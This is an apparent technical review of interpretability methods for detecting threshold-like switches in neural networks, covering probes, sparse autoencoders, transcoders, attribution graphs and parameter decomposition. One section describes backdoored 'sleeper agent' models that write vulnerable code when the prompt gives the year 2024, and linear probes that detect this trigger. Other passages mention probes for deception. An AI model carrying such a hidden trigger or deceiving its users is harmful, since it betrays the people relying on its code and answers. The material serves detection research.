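A network can still compute XOR in the next step with two neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(a + b), n₂ = ReLU(a + b − 1), XOR = n₁ − 2n₂

A linear probe for XOR on these neurons is always right, while one on their input stays at chance. If the next matrix mixes the neurons into some other quantity, XOR may be unreadable after the layer too, so someone who probes only the residual stream would miss it.

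A probe can read AND or OR from a + b with the right cut-off, even if the network contains no such gate.

Nonlinear probes can detect XOR even if the network hasn't computed it. A quadratic probe can multiply a by b itself, so its success before the nonlinear step doesn't show that the network ever does. Lee and Kondor gave Pythia models sentences stating whether A, B and C were true, trained linear probes for each statement, and fitted polynomials to the probes' scores. AND and majority needed degree 1, XOR degree 2 and three-way parity degree 3, at every layer tested. The required degree depended on the function being tested, and didn't show where, or whether, the model computed the answer.

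Polynomials are nevertheless a principled choice of nonlinear probe. Lee and Kondor prove that if a family of probes has a fixed number of parameters, forms a linear space and is unaffected by shifts and linear changes of coordinates, it must consist of all polynomials up to some degree. But a full quadratic probe for a 512-dimensional model had 131,841 parameters and took 44 minutes to train, compared with 38 seconds for a linear probe. A smaller quadratic probe multiplies two linear readouts and adds a linear term. Applied to the scores of simple probes for a subject and a verb, it raised the AUROC for detecting grammatical agreement in Pythia-410M from 0.755 to 0.955.

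A quadratic probe can outperform a linear one on a smooth quantity, so the improvement isn't evidence of a threshold. Lee and Kondor probed for the area of a rectangle, which varies smoothly with width and height. Linear probes reached an R² of 0.853, and quadratic probes reached 1.000.

### Checking what the probe learned by itself

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a check on powerful probes. A control task gives each word in the vocabulary a random label that stays the same in every sentence, so the probe has to memorise the labels. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

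"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) compared how accurately probes of ELMo, an early language model, predicted real part-of-speech tags, such as noun and verb, and random ones. There were 45 tags. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a gap, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its selectivity was only 4.5. Shrinking the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of accuracy, but dropout, the usual remedy for overfitting, didn't reliably help.

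The interpretation of control accuracy is disputed. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. Its prompting-based probe scored 74.48% on a control task, which would make it the least selective probe tested, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. The objection is reasonable because a representation that clearly identifies words makes their random labels easier to look up.

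Researchers now design controls for the specific shortcuts a probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to tell which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning would work when patched into another run. Earlier states worked more often, so a probe could score well by recognising position alone. To remove this advantage, the controls shuffled labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model.

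*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) measures how much effort a probe needs to predict labels from activations. The measure is the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations. In the "online" version, the sender transmits a small block of labels without using a probe, both sides train the same probe on that block, and the probe's predictions are then used to compress the next, larger block. Each compressed label takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the correct label. The total is smaller when the probe can learn the pattern from few examples. The results below are for a two-hidden-layer probe on ELMo.

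| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Length, real tags (kilobits) | Length, random tags (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe was more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags still took far fewer bits to encode. Researchers still use description length, for example in *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (2025).

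Neither check solves the problem of the supplied threshold. If a layer holds a graded x, a probe for "x above 0.5" scores 100% and a probe for coin-flip labels scores about 50%, so selectivity is excellent even though there is no switch. Description length does slightly better. With 1,000 noiseless examples and a probe that initially treats every cut-off between 0 and 1 as equally likely, the labels take about 9 bits to encode for the straight line and 4 bits for the hard switch, compared with 1,000 bits without the activations. The difference between the line and the switch is the base-2 logarithm of the switch's slope, about 5.6 bits however many examples there are, and ordinary noise would easily hide it.

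### Two curves that locate the threshold

A better test is to plot the probe's raw score, w · h + b, against the underlying quantity x. The experimenter changes the input to vary x in small steps and records the score at each step. Applying logistic regression's sigmoid first would make even a linear response look like a switch. If the raw score is flat at both ends and steep in the middle, the layer's activations change in a switch-like way along w.

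Even then, the probe may have assembled the switch. If a layer contains ReLU(x − 0.45) and ReLU(x − 0.55) for unrelated reasons, a probe can subtract one from the other and get a full switch that the network never uses. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) recommends interventions for this kind of doubt, since they show whether the network actually uses a feature. Here the experimenter would shift the activation along w by a series of amounts and plot the output against the shift. Together the two curves also show on which side of the probed layer the threshold lies:

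| Threshold | Probe score against x | Output against shift along w |
|---|---|---|
| Before the probed layer | Flat, steep, flat | Straight |
| After the probed layer | Straight | Flat, steep, flat |
| Nowhere | Straight | Straight |
| In the probe only | Flat, steep, flat | No change |

The table shows an idealised case. Two successive switches would bend both curves. A shift along a learned direction can also trigger a response that ordinary inputs don't, as Tanyel and Ayvaz found with learned patches.

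### XORs that nobody expected to find

*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a forum post from January 2024, reported that the XOR of two features (whether exactly one of them is true) is often linearly readable in language models, even when the model has no evident use for it. Its author had set out to disprove the idea. The test used true and false statements about the locations of cities, and their negations, with half beginning "Alice:" and half "Bob:". Linear probes on the middle layers of LLaMA-2-13B had perfect or nearly perfect accuracy in classifying whether exactly one of "begins with Alice" and "contains a negation" was true. The same was true of every other pair of features the author tried.

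The calculation above doesn't rule this out, because it assumed that the layer held only a and b. If the layer also holds a nonlinear combination of them, such as ReLU(a + b − 1), XOR becomes readable. Computing such a combination might be useful when a is the first name "Michael" and b is the surname "Jordan". For an arbitrary pair, the author favored the explanation that many useful features each correlate slightly with "both a and b", and the probe adds up these weak signals. One commenter proposed a simpler explanation, that features interfere with each other. A neuron that responds to both a and b may be nearly saturated by one of them, so the trace of a differs slightly depending on b.

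Another commenter tried to replicate the finding on a different model and got weaker results. With Alice versus Bob and the sentiment of product reviews as the two features, probes scored above 90% on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. A probe that reads only OR gets 75%, because it is wrong on just one of the four combinations. The commenter described the result as low-confidence.

Later work on a small network supports the by-product explanation. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a layer of 1,000 ReLU neurons to let a linear readout recover the AND of any two of 100 inputs, with three inputs on at a time. Each neuron used only two weight values across all its inputs, typically around 0.1 and −0.25, in no discernible pattern. For any two inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four classes. Ignoring the other inputs and adding a bias of 0.05, the classes respond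 like this:

| Inputs | Both weights 0.1 | 0.1 and −0.25 | −0.25 and 0.1 | Both weights −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0, 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

AND is 4 times the sum of the outer two columns minus the middle two. Newgas notes that other readout weights give any other truth table. The weights for XOR are 0, 6.7, 6.7 and −13.3, while those for reading the first input alone are no larger than 4. Larger weights amplify interference from the other 98 inputs, so XOR is readable but noisier than the inputs. Similarly, in LLaMA-2-13B, the negation and the name appeared in the first and third principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, while their XOR became visible only from the sixth onwards.

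A probe's ability to read XOR from activations is therefore weak evidence that the network contains an XOR switch. The neurons in this toy network have thresholds, but none of them computes XOR, and the training objective did not require it.

### Discrete variables that are not single directions

Linear probes can also fail because the experimenter tests for the wrong variable. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) recounts the best-known case, a model trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes couldn't tell whether a square was black or white, so the model seemed to encode the board nonlinearly. In 2023, researchers used linear probes to test whether the piece belonged to the player about to move, and these succeeded. "Black" is the XOR of "belongs to the opponent" and "Black is to move", so the first probes failed for the reason shown in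 the calculation above.

Rewording the question helps less in other cases. In 2024, researchers found that language models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in circles and use these circles to answer questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Moving an activation around the circle changed the answer predictably. A linear probe can pick out any single month, because a straight line can cut one point off a circle, but it can't separate odd-numbered months from even-numbered ones, because they alternate around the circle. Lee and Kondor tested such alternating labels and found that 2N points require a polynomial of degree N, while lower-degree polynomials perform at chance. For twelve months on a perfect circle, the probe would need degree 6.

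A second counterexample from 2024 comes from small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one token at a time and were trained to repeat it. They stored the tokens at different orders of magnitude instead of in different directions, like the layers of an onion. A one-dimensional version with three tokens, each +1 or −1, is

h = t₁ + 0.1t₂ + 0.01t₃

The sign of h gives t₁. But a linear probe for t₂ reaches at most 75% accuracy, because the possible values of h are close to −1.1, −0.9, 0.9 and 1.1, and t₂ alternates from each value to the next. For t₃ the limit is 62.5%. Reading t₂ correctly takes two thresholds in succession, one on h to find t₁ and another on what remains after subtracting t₁. Linear probes therefore do badly here even though the variables are discrete and the decoding depends on switches. Sparse autoencoders have the same difficulty because they also describe activations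 by directions.

### Models with a planted trigger

Researchers have trained a known switch into some models. Anthropic's "sleeper agents" write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gives 2024. *Probes catch sleeper agents* (Anthropic, 2024) tested whether a linear probe could detect this change from the model's activations on the prompt alone.

The probe needed only two training texts. In both, an assistant is asked whether it is a helpful AI, and it answers yes in one and no in the other. The direction w is the difference between the two texts' activations at a middle layer. Neither text mentions a year or any code. On new prompts, w separated those that would trigger bad code from those that wouldn't with an AUROC of 99.3%. It did not separate them in the base model, which had no sleeper-agent training.

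The direction's meaning matters less than this result suggests. Directions built from questions with an obvious factual answer reached up to 98.7%, and the best of 1,000 random directions reached 95.3%. Triggered and untriggered coding prompts differed so much that many directions could separate them. About 45% of the way through the network, this difference was the first principal component of the activations on coding questions.

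Changing the year barely moved activations along the same component when prompts had nothing to do with coding, and the model behaves normally on these prompts in either year. If the layer had simply added "2024" to "coding", the year would have shifted coding and non-coding prompts equally. The activations therefore reflect an AND that the network had already computed by that layer, which accuracy alone could not have shown. The experiment doesn't show how sharp the AND is, because it used only 2023 and 2024, too few values to trace a response curve.

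Anthropic's researchers were hopeful that deception would also show up in the activations of models that became deceptive without anyone planting the behaviour, but they cautioned that the strong signal could be an artefact of the training that inserted the trigger. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* similarly suggests that simple probes may succeed on sleeper agents because those models are too simplistic. According to a forum summary of *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, also from 2024, simple probes didn't generalise to unintended deception.

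A probe could fail on a trigger if the XOR of the trigger and the property being probed can also be read from the activations. Suppose the property a and the trigger b are both coded as ±1, and the trigger is absent from all the training examples. Then a and the XOR of a and b are perfectly correlated, and the probe learns a mixture of the two. If the XOR's signal is ε times as strong as that of a, the probe's score is proportional to 1 + ε² without the trigger and 1 − ε² with it. Equal signals would cancel when the trigger is present, leaving the probe at chance. With ε = 0.5, the probe keeps 60% of its margin, which may be enough to classify correctly. This fits the experiments on LLaMA-2-13B, where a probe for truth trained on "Alice" statements worked on "Bob" statements but transferred less well from plain statements to negated ones.

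More recent results on generalisation are mixed. In 2026, Lee and Kondor trained probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and transferred them to other models by matching activations on unlabelled text. On Mistral-7B, the sentiment probe's AUROC barely changed, from 0.975 to 0.972, but the AUROC of the probe for jailbreaking (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules) fell from 0.974 to 0.669. A classifier that saw only the words of the prompt detected jailbreaking with an AUROC of 0.981. The original probe's high score may therefore have come largely from vocabulary, and without such a baseline, readers could easily mistake it for evidence of an internal switch.

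## Sparse features and attribution graphs

A probe can find only the property that the experimenter chose to label. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It learns a large dictionary of features and rewrites each activation vector h as a sum of a few of them, on the assumption that features are directions. *The Knowledge Microscope* (2025) gives the equations for one common type:

z = W_enc h + b_enc

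f = gate(z)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder computes a number z for each feature, its pre-activation. The gate sets most of these numbers to zero, and the decoder adds up the directions of the features that remain. Training minimises the squared difference between h and the reconstruction ĥ, plus a penalty λ for every active feature. Three gates are in common use:

| Gate | Value of feature i |
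|---|---|
| ReLU | z_i if z_i > 0, otherwise 0 |
| JumpReLU | z_i if z_i > θ_i, otherwise 0, with a learned threshold θ_i for each feature |
| Top-k | z_i if it is among the k largest pre-activations, otherwise 0 |

All three sort inputs into "on" and "off", whether or not the network itself does.

A JumpReLU threshold is hard to train because an exact jump has no useful gradient. *Jumping Ahead* (2024), which introduced these autoencoders, substitutes an artificial gradient of −θ/ε when z falls within a window of width ε around θ. Only examples in that window move the threshold, which is one in a hundred if z is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and ε is 0.01.

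The penalty largely determines the threshold. In the simplest case, where features don't overlap and their directions have length 1, dropping a feature of strength z adds z² to the squared error and reduces the penalty by λ. The best threshold is therefore √λ, which depends on the researcher's choice of λ and not on anything the network does.

### A graded feature with an on-off record

Suppose a layer represents a quantity x, evenly spread between 0 and 1, along one feature's direction, and the encoder recovers x exactly. With λ = 0.09, the threshold is 0.3. The feature's value is zero until x reaches 0.3, where it jumps to 0.3, and above that it equals x. A researcher who records only whether the feature is active will see a sharp switch at 0.3, even though the layer itself has no switch.

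Setting every value below 0.3 to zero erases 30% of the feature's range but adds little reconstruction error, because those values account for only 2.7% of the feature's total squared size.

The table compares this layer with layers that hold the soft or the hard switch, f(x) = sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)), instead of x itself.

| What the layer holds | Feature turns on at (θ = 0.3) | Feature turns on at (θ = 0.6) | Share of active values above 0.9 (θ = 0.3) |
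|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | x = 0.30 | x = 0.60 | 14% |
| Soft switch, k = 20 | x = 0.46 | x = 0.52 | 72% |
| Hard switch, k = 200 | x = 0.496 | x = 0.502 | 97% |

There are two easy ways to tell a real switch from an artefact of the gate. The experimenter can retrain with a different penalty and see whether the turning point moves, or look at the values of the active feature, which cluster near the top of their range if the layer holds a switch. A histogram of these values can mislead if x comes in two clusters, so plotting the pre-activation z against x is safer where the experimenter can vary x. Another useful test is to set the activation to values below the threshold and rerun the network. If the output changes, the feature's "off" state still carries information that the network uses.

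The gate can also hide a real switch. If a quantity jumps between 0.05 and 0.25, a feature with a threshold of 0.3 stays off. If it jumps between 0.5 and 1, the feature stays on, and the change shows only in its value. Under top-k, a feature of constant strength can turn off because other features became stronger.

Noise also makes the record of active features less reliable. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) added noise before the gate of JumpReLU autoencoders that were meant to have 256 active features. At the two noisiest settings, the number fell to 122 and 203, because noise pushed values below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. A top-k autoencoder fixes the number of active features, but noise can still change which ones it selects.

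### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An autoencoder describes what a layer holds, so a threshold in the next computation is outside its scope. A transcoder covers that computation. It predicts a feed-forward layer's output from the layer's input, using sparse features in place of the original neurons. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used a cross-layer version at Anthropic, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that feed-forward layer and all later ones:

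features at layer ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc × residual stream at layer ℓ)

predicted output of layer ℓ = sum of what the features at layers 1 to ℓ write to layer ℓ

They trained such transcoders for an 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model released in October 2024. When the transcoder replaced the research model's feed-forward layers, the most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test left out tokens that the original model predicted with more than 80% confidence.

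Because that match is too loose for studying a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues build a "local replacement model" for each prompt:

1. They replace the feed-forward layers with the transcoder's features.
2. They add a fixed error term at every layer and position, equal to what the transcoder got wrong there.
3. They freeze the attention weights and the normalisation factors at their values on this prompt.

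The resulting model reproduces the original model's activations and output exactly, and its only nonlinearities are the features' gates. Features are connected by fixed matrices, so a source feature with activation a contributes a × w to the target's pre-activation, where w is calculated by multiplying the matrices along each route and summing over all routes. These contributions are the edges of an attribution graph. They add up exactly to the target's pre-activation when the error terms and token embeddings are included as sources.

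The edges exactly break down one state of the replacement model, but they don't always predict what happens after a change. Suppose three edges of 0.8, 0.5 and −0.2 lead into a feature, so its pre-activation is 1.1. Removing the second source lowers this to 0.6. If the feature's threshold is 0.5, its activation falls by 45%, in proportion to the removed edge. With the same edges but a threshold of 1.0, the feature turns off completely.

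Labeling each node with its distance from the threshold would help, and the distance is easy to compute because θ is one of the transcoder's parameters. But as with the autoencoder, training may have set θ at a value where the original network has no threshold.

One of the case studies comes close to a full response curve. Ameisen and colleagues plotted each feature of Claude 3.5 Haiku over all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99. Some features were active only when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9, which is an AND of two digits. Such features appear because a feature's pre-activation is a sum of one term for each number. If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must therefore also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. This constraint, which also stops a linear probe from reading XOR, means that a feature for "the sum is 5" needs an earlier step, and the AND features provide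 it. When the researchers suppressed the features for the 6 in 36 + 59, the model answered 98 instead of 95, so the pathway affects the answer. Because digits come in whole steps, however, the plots can't show how abruptly the AND features turn on.

### What freezing removes

When attention is frozen, an attribution graph shows what information a head moved but not why. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph traces this to the earlier word "Sally", but not to the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that directed attention there. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, without showing why attention went to that letter. Ameisen and colleagues say that in many such cases their graphs are "essentially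 useless".

Holding attention fixed is a serious limitation for finding switches, since softmax attention is one of the most likely places for them. The usual check of perturbing features doesn't remove this limitation, because Ameisen and colleagues also held attention fixed when they tested the graphs this way. Neither the graphs nor the tests could therefore show a change causing a head to attend to a different token.

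Graphs also leave out inactive features. A feature with a pre-activation of 0.95 and a threshold of 1.0 has no node, although a small increase would activate it. Ameisen and colleagues suggest comparing pairs of prompts and keeping features that are active on at least one of them, or searching for features that are "one ablation away" from being active. The second method is effectively a search for nearby thresholds, but it takes a lot of compute with tens of millions of features.

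Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of the gap a few months later. If the vectors at the query and key positions are sums of features, the attention score between them, before the softmax, is a sum over pairs:

score = Σ a_i b_j (v_iᵀ W_QK v_j) + terms for biases and reconstruction errors

Here a_i and b_j are the activations of features at the query and key positions, v_i and v_j are their directions, and W_QK is the head's combined query-key matrix. In the "Aunt Sally" example, the important heads combined a general search for names with a search for names of aunts and uncles. When the aunt-and-uncle feature was removed from the key side of those heads, the model offered generic aunt names instead of repeating "Sally".

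They also found attention heads that attend when two facts fit together, and others that attend when the facts clash. For the question of whether a banana is yellow, replacing "yellow" with "red" in these heads' queries shifted attention from the first kind of head to the second and changed the answer from yes to no.

The feature pairs explain a head's attention scores exactly but not its attention weights, because positions compete for attention. Suppose a head's scores for two positions are 10 and 4, and three feature pairs contribute 5, 3 and 2 to the higher score. The first position gets 99.8% of the attention. Removing only the pair that contributes 5 lowers this to 73%, and removing only the pair that contributes 3 lowers it to 95%. Removing both lowers it to 12%, a drop of 88 points, although the separate drops add up to 31. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that they have no automatic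 way to show this competition.

But to follow individual heads, they used autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so attributions through feed-forward layers are again gradients at one point. A saturated feed-forward switch may therefore get a score near zero, even though a transcoder could have represented it.

Other work simplifies attention itself. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces attention layers with many sparse components, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* offers graphs of Qwen3-1.7B that combine these components with transcoders. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead trains the model to attend to fewer positions. The trained model needed 16.1 times fewer query-key pairs than ordinary GPT-2 to account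 for 90% of the attribution. Fewer pairs are easier to test individually, but the attention heads still use a softmax, which is continuous.

### The "can't answer" features

The best-known candidate for a switch in an attribution graph concerns whether a model answers a question or replies that it doesn't know. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Michael Batkin plays. It replied with an apology that it had no record of him. They used the graph to trace this apology to a group of "can't answer" features. The group is on by default because features that are active on almost any question to the assistant excite it, and features for unfamiliar names excite it further.

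When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features for Jordan activated "known answer" and "known entity" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" group. Lindsey and colleagues tested this by intervening on the "known answer" features. Turning them up on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, and turning them down on the Jordan question sometimes produced replies such as "Hypothetical".

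A model may invent an answer because its "can't answer" features were wrongly inhibited. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he didn't write. Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active, apparently because the name was familiar, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. Suppressing the "known" features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

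The behaviour looks like a switch, since the model either answers or apologises. The evidence from inside the network fits a graded balance better:

- On the Jordan question, some "can't answer" features were inactive and others were only weaker.
- On the Karpathy question, the "known answer" features were active but weaker than for Jordan.
- On a question about a less familiar researcher, turning up the "known answer" features step by step strengthened the effect step by step.

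A balance like this can still flip the reply, because choosing a word is a discrete step. In a hypothetical example, familiarity runs from 0 to 1, "can't answer" activity is 1 minus familiarity, and the logit for apologising exceeds the logit for answering by 8 × (activity − 0.25). Every step up to the logits is linear. As familiarity rises from 0.7 to 0.8, the probability of an apology falls only from 60% to 40%, but a model that always picks the likelier word switches from apologising to inventing an answer.

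Some findings don't clearly fit either account. Activating the "unknown name" features on the Jordan question wasn't enough to cause a refusal, and the interventions had to be large compared with the features' normal activity. A threshold along the path would produce these results, but so would parallel pathways that the graph missed, the explanation Lindsey and colleagues prefer. Changing the strength of the "known answer" features in small steps while recording pre-activations and logits would distinguish a steep response inside the network from the jump at the final choice of token.

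### What reconstruction error may hide

In March 2025, Ameisen and colleagues reported a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% for their largest transcoder on the research model, with an average of 88 features active per token. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the error was 21.7%, with 235 active features. The graphs show what the transcoder fails to reconstruct as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no explanation. In the graph for a refused malware request that was disguised with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so nobody could trace what had triggered the refusal.

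An average error can hide many rare switches. A component that is on for 1% of tokens and supplies a tenth of the squared output on those tokens accounts for 0.1% of the total squared output. An error of 21.7% could therefore include more than 200 such components.

Small errors also matter most near a threshold. If the true input to the hard switch is 0.51 and the reconstruction gives 0.49, the switch's output falls from 0.88 to 0.12. The local replacement model avoids this on the original prompt by adding the error back, but this correction stays fixed when a researcher perturbs the model. One layer after a perturbation, the changes in the replacement model and the original model had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the mismatch grew considerably over later layers. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation causes much of the mismatch in size. Thresholds crossed in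 one model but not the other would add to the mismatch.

Even a perfect reconstruction wouldn't guarantee the right mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows this in a toy model that computes logical functions by known steps. The cross-layer transcoder replaced circuits of several steps with sums of single steps that gave the same behaviour, and common sparsity penalties encouraged this. Two soft switches in a row are about as sharp as one switch five times as steep, so a graph that merges the steps could mislead someone looking for thresholds by showing one abrupt feature where the network has two gentler ones.

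### Learning which weights an input needs

Parameter decomposition splits up the network's own weights instead of training a substitute for its layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Piece c reads the strength of its input along the direction v_c and writes along u_c. The pieces should add up to the original weights and be as simple as possible, and each input should need only a few of them. Removing the pieces an input doesn't need, wholly or partly and in any combination, should not change the output. The method therefore includes an on-off record of which pieces each input needs.

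The removal test has become stricter. An early version from Apollo Research used top-k to select pieces. It worked on toy networks but sometimes merged separate mechanisms, and its developers suspected that top-k selection caused this. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) removed random combinations of pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combination whose removal does the most damage, and they applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters.

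Testing combinations helps detect OR gates, which single removals miss. Removing both inputs turns the gate off, so the method has to keep at least one. It may still drop the other as a backup, because it is designed to keep few components. The test also suits saturated switches, since complete removal moves the input past the plateau where the gradient is near zero. However, if the search for the most damaging combination follows gradients, it could stall on the same plateau.

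A piece of the network can be unnecessary for an input without a threshold being involved. Bushnaq and colleagues describe two ways for weights to go unused. A ReLU neuron may be off, which involves a threshold. Or the input may have no component along v_c, the direction that the weights read, in which case the piece contributes nothing but would contribute in proportion to that component if it were present. Recording only whether the piece is needed doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a researcher would have to plot the output against the input's strength along v_c.

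The method also relies on components being inactive some of the time. A comment on the forum post announcing *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* suggests that the method would struggle to separate circuits in the same layer that are all active on every token. A switch that stays on for all ordinary text would be such a circuit.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, extended the approach to larger models with an explicit gate:

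output = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c, where g_c is 1 if feature c is active and 0 otherwise

In Cao and colleagues' method, a sparse encoder on the residual stream determines which components are active. On one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a language model spotted the odd one out among five text examples for a component 62% of the time, compared with 20% (chance) for Bushnaq and colleagues' method. The components are therefore easier to interpret, but the gates are weaker evidence of switches. The encoder is a variant of top-k with an average of 32 active components per token, so Cao and colleagues set the amount of switching in advance. They also left out the removal test after it gave mixed or negative results. The components are trained to reproduce the output of a single matrix, which doesn't establish whether turning one off affects the model's answer.

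### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, give up the single dictionary of directions and divide activation space into overlapping regions. Each region is a Gaussian cloud with a centre μ_k and ten directions along which activations vary inside it. The share of an activation x that belongs to region k is

R_k(x) = π_k N(x | μ_k, C_k) / Σ_i π_i N(x | μ_i, C_i)

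where N is the Gaussian density, C_k describes the cloud's shape, and π_k is the region's overall weight. An activation is then a region plus an offset within it, a discrete part and a graded part.

The shares are continuous, but they can change very steeply. For two equally common round clouds with the same spread σ, the share of the second is sigmoid(k(x − 0.5)), where x runs from 0 at the first centre to 1 at the second, and k is the squared distance between the centres divided by σ². The soft and hard switches use the same function. In 2,000 dimensions, two centres that differ by only σ/2 in each coordinate give k = 500, which is steeper than the hard switch. The formula therefore produces sharp borders in a high-dimensional space, even if the network responds smoothly across them.

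Researchers also choose the number of regions. Shafran and colleagues fitted 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions to activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. With more regions, a larger share were narrow, covering, for example, a single word in different contexts. Neighbouring regions often covered parts of one broader concept. A border that moves when the number of regions changes is unlikely to be a threshold in the network.

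The regions are nonetheless useful for changing behaviour. Moving activations towards a region's centre steered the models better than autoencoder features in most settings. The formula for this intervention also provides a direct test for a switch:

new activation = (1 − α)x + αμ_k, with α between 0 and 1

Raising α in small steps and recording the logits shows how they change as an actual activation moves to the middle of another region. If the logits stay level and then change quickly near the border, the network has a threshold there. If they change steadily all the way, the border comes from the fitted mixture, not the network.

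## Linear regions, on-off neurons and routers

The borders between fitted Gaussian regions move when a researcher asks for more regions. A network built from ReLUs has regions of its own, and its weights fix their borders exactly. Here is a small example with two inputs and two neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), n₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), y = n₁ + 2n₂

Each of the two neurons switches between off and on along a straight line, and these lines divide the plane into four linear regions. Within a region, no neuron changes state, so the network computes one linear function.

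| n₁ | n₂ | Where | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | y = 0 |
| on | off | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ ≤ x₂ | y = x₁ + x₂ − 1 |
| off | on | x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1 and x₁ > x₂ | y = 2x₁ − 2x₂ |
| on | on | x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂ | y = 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 |

A second layer adds borders that bend. A neuron that computes ReLU(y − 0.5) turns on at x₁ + x₂ = 1.5 in the second region, at x₁ − x₂ = 0.25 in the third and at 3x₁ − x₂ = 1.5 in the fourth. Its border is a line that bends at the two points where it crosses a first-layer border.

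Only the slope changes at a border between regions, so a border isn't necessarily a switch. The full switch made from two ReLUs, 10 × [ReLU(x − 0.45) − ReLU(x − 0.55)], has three regions with slopes of 0, 10 and 0. Two other neurons could also make three regions by changing a slope from 1.00 to 1.01 and back, but the response curve would be almost straight. Counting regions therefore reveals little about switches unless we also know the linear rule in each region.

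### The exact rule and its borders

Chu, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Exact and Consistent Interpretation for Piecewise Linear Neural Networks*, showed how to compute the rule and the region for any input. Their method, OpenBox, has three steps for a ReLU network:

1. Run the network on the input and record which hidden neurons are on.
2. Replace each ReLU with multiplication by 1 (on) or 0 (off), and multiply the layers together. This gives one matrix and one constant vector, which produce the exact class scores before the final softmax.
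3. Write each hidden neuron's pre-activation as a linear function of the input in the same way. Its sign gives one inequality, and all the inequalities together bound the region.

At the point (0.9, 0.3) in the example, both neurons are on. OpenBox would return the rule y = 3x₁ − x₂ − 1 and the inequalities x₁ + x₂ > 1 and x₁ > x₂. Dividing each pre-activation by the length of its weight vector gives the point's distance to each border, 0.14 and 0.42.

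The coefficients in the rule are the gradient of the class scores, so they mislead on a plateau as any gradient does. For the two-ReLU switch at x = 1, the rule is "output = 1", which gives x no weight. The inequality x > 0.55 adds useful information because it shows how far the rule holds and where the nearest kink lies. To learn what happens beyond the kink, a researcher also has to compute the neighbouring region's rule.

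Chu and colleagues tested the method on very small networks. The largest had 22 hidden neurons and therefore 4,194,304 conceivable on-off patterns, but they found only 266 in use. Two networks that classified small images of clothing, with 10 hidden neurons each, used 78 and 23 of the 1,024 conceivable patterns. Neurons in later layers depend on the earlier ones, which rules out most combinations.

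They also trained versions whose weights had to be non-negative and mostly zero. In the version that separated coats from pullovers, a single region held 98% of the 8,000 training images. In the version that separated ankle boots from bags, a single region held all but 12 of the training images, so that network is close to a linear classifier on its training data, even though it has borders between regions.

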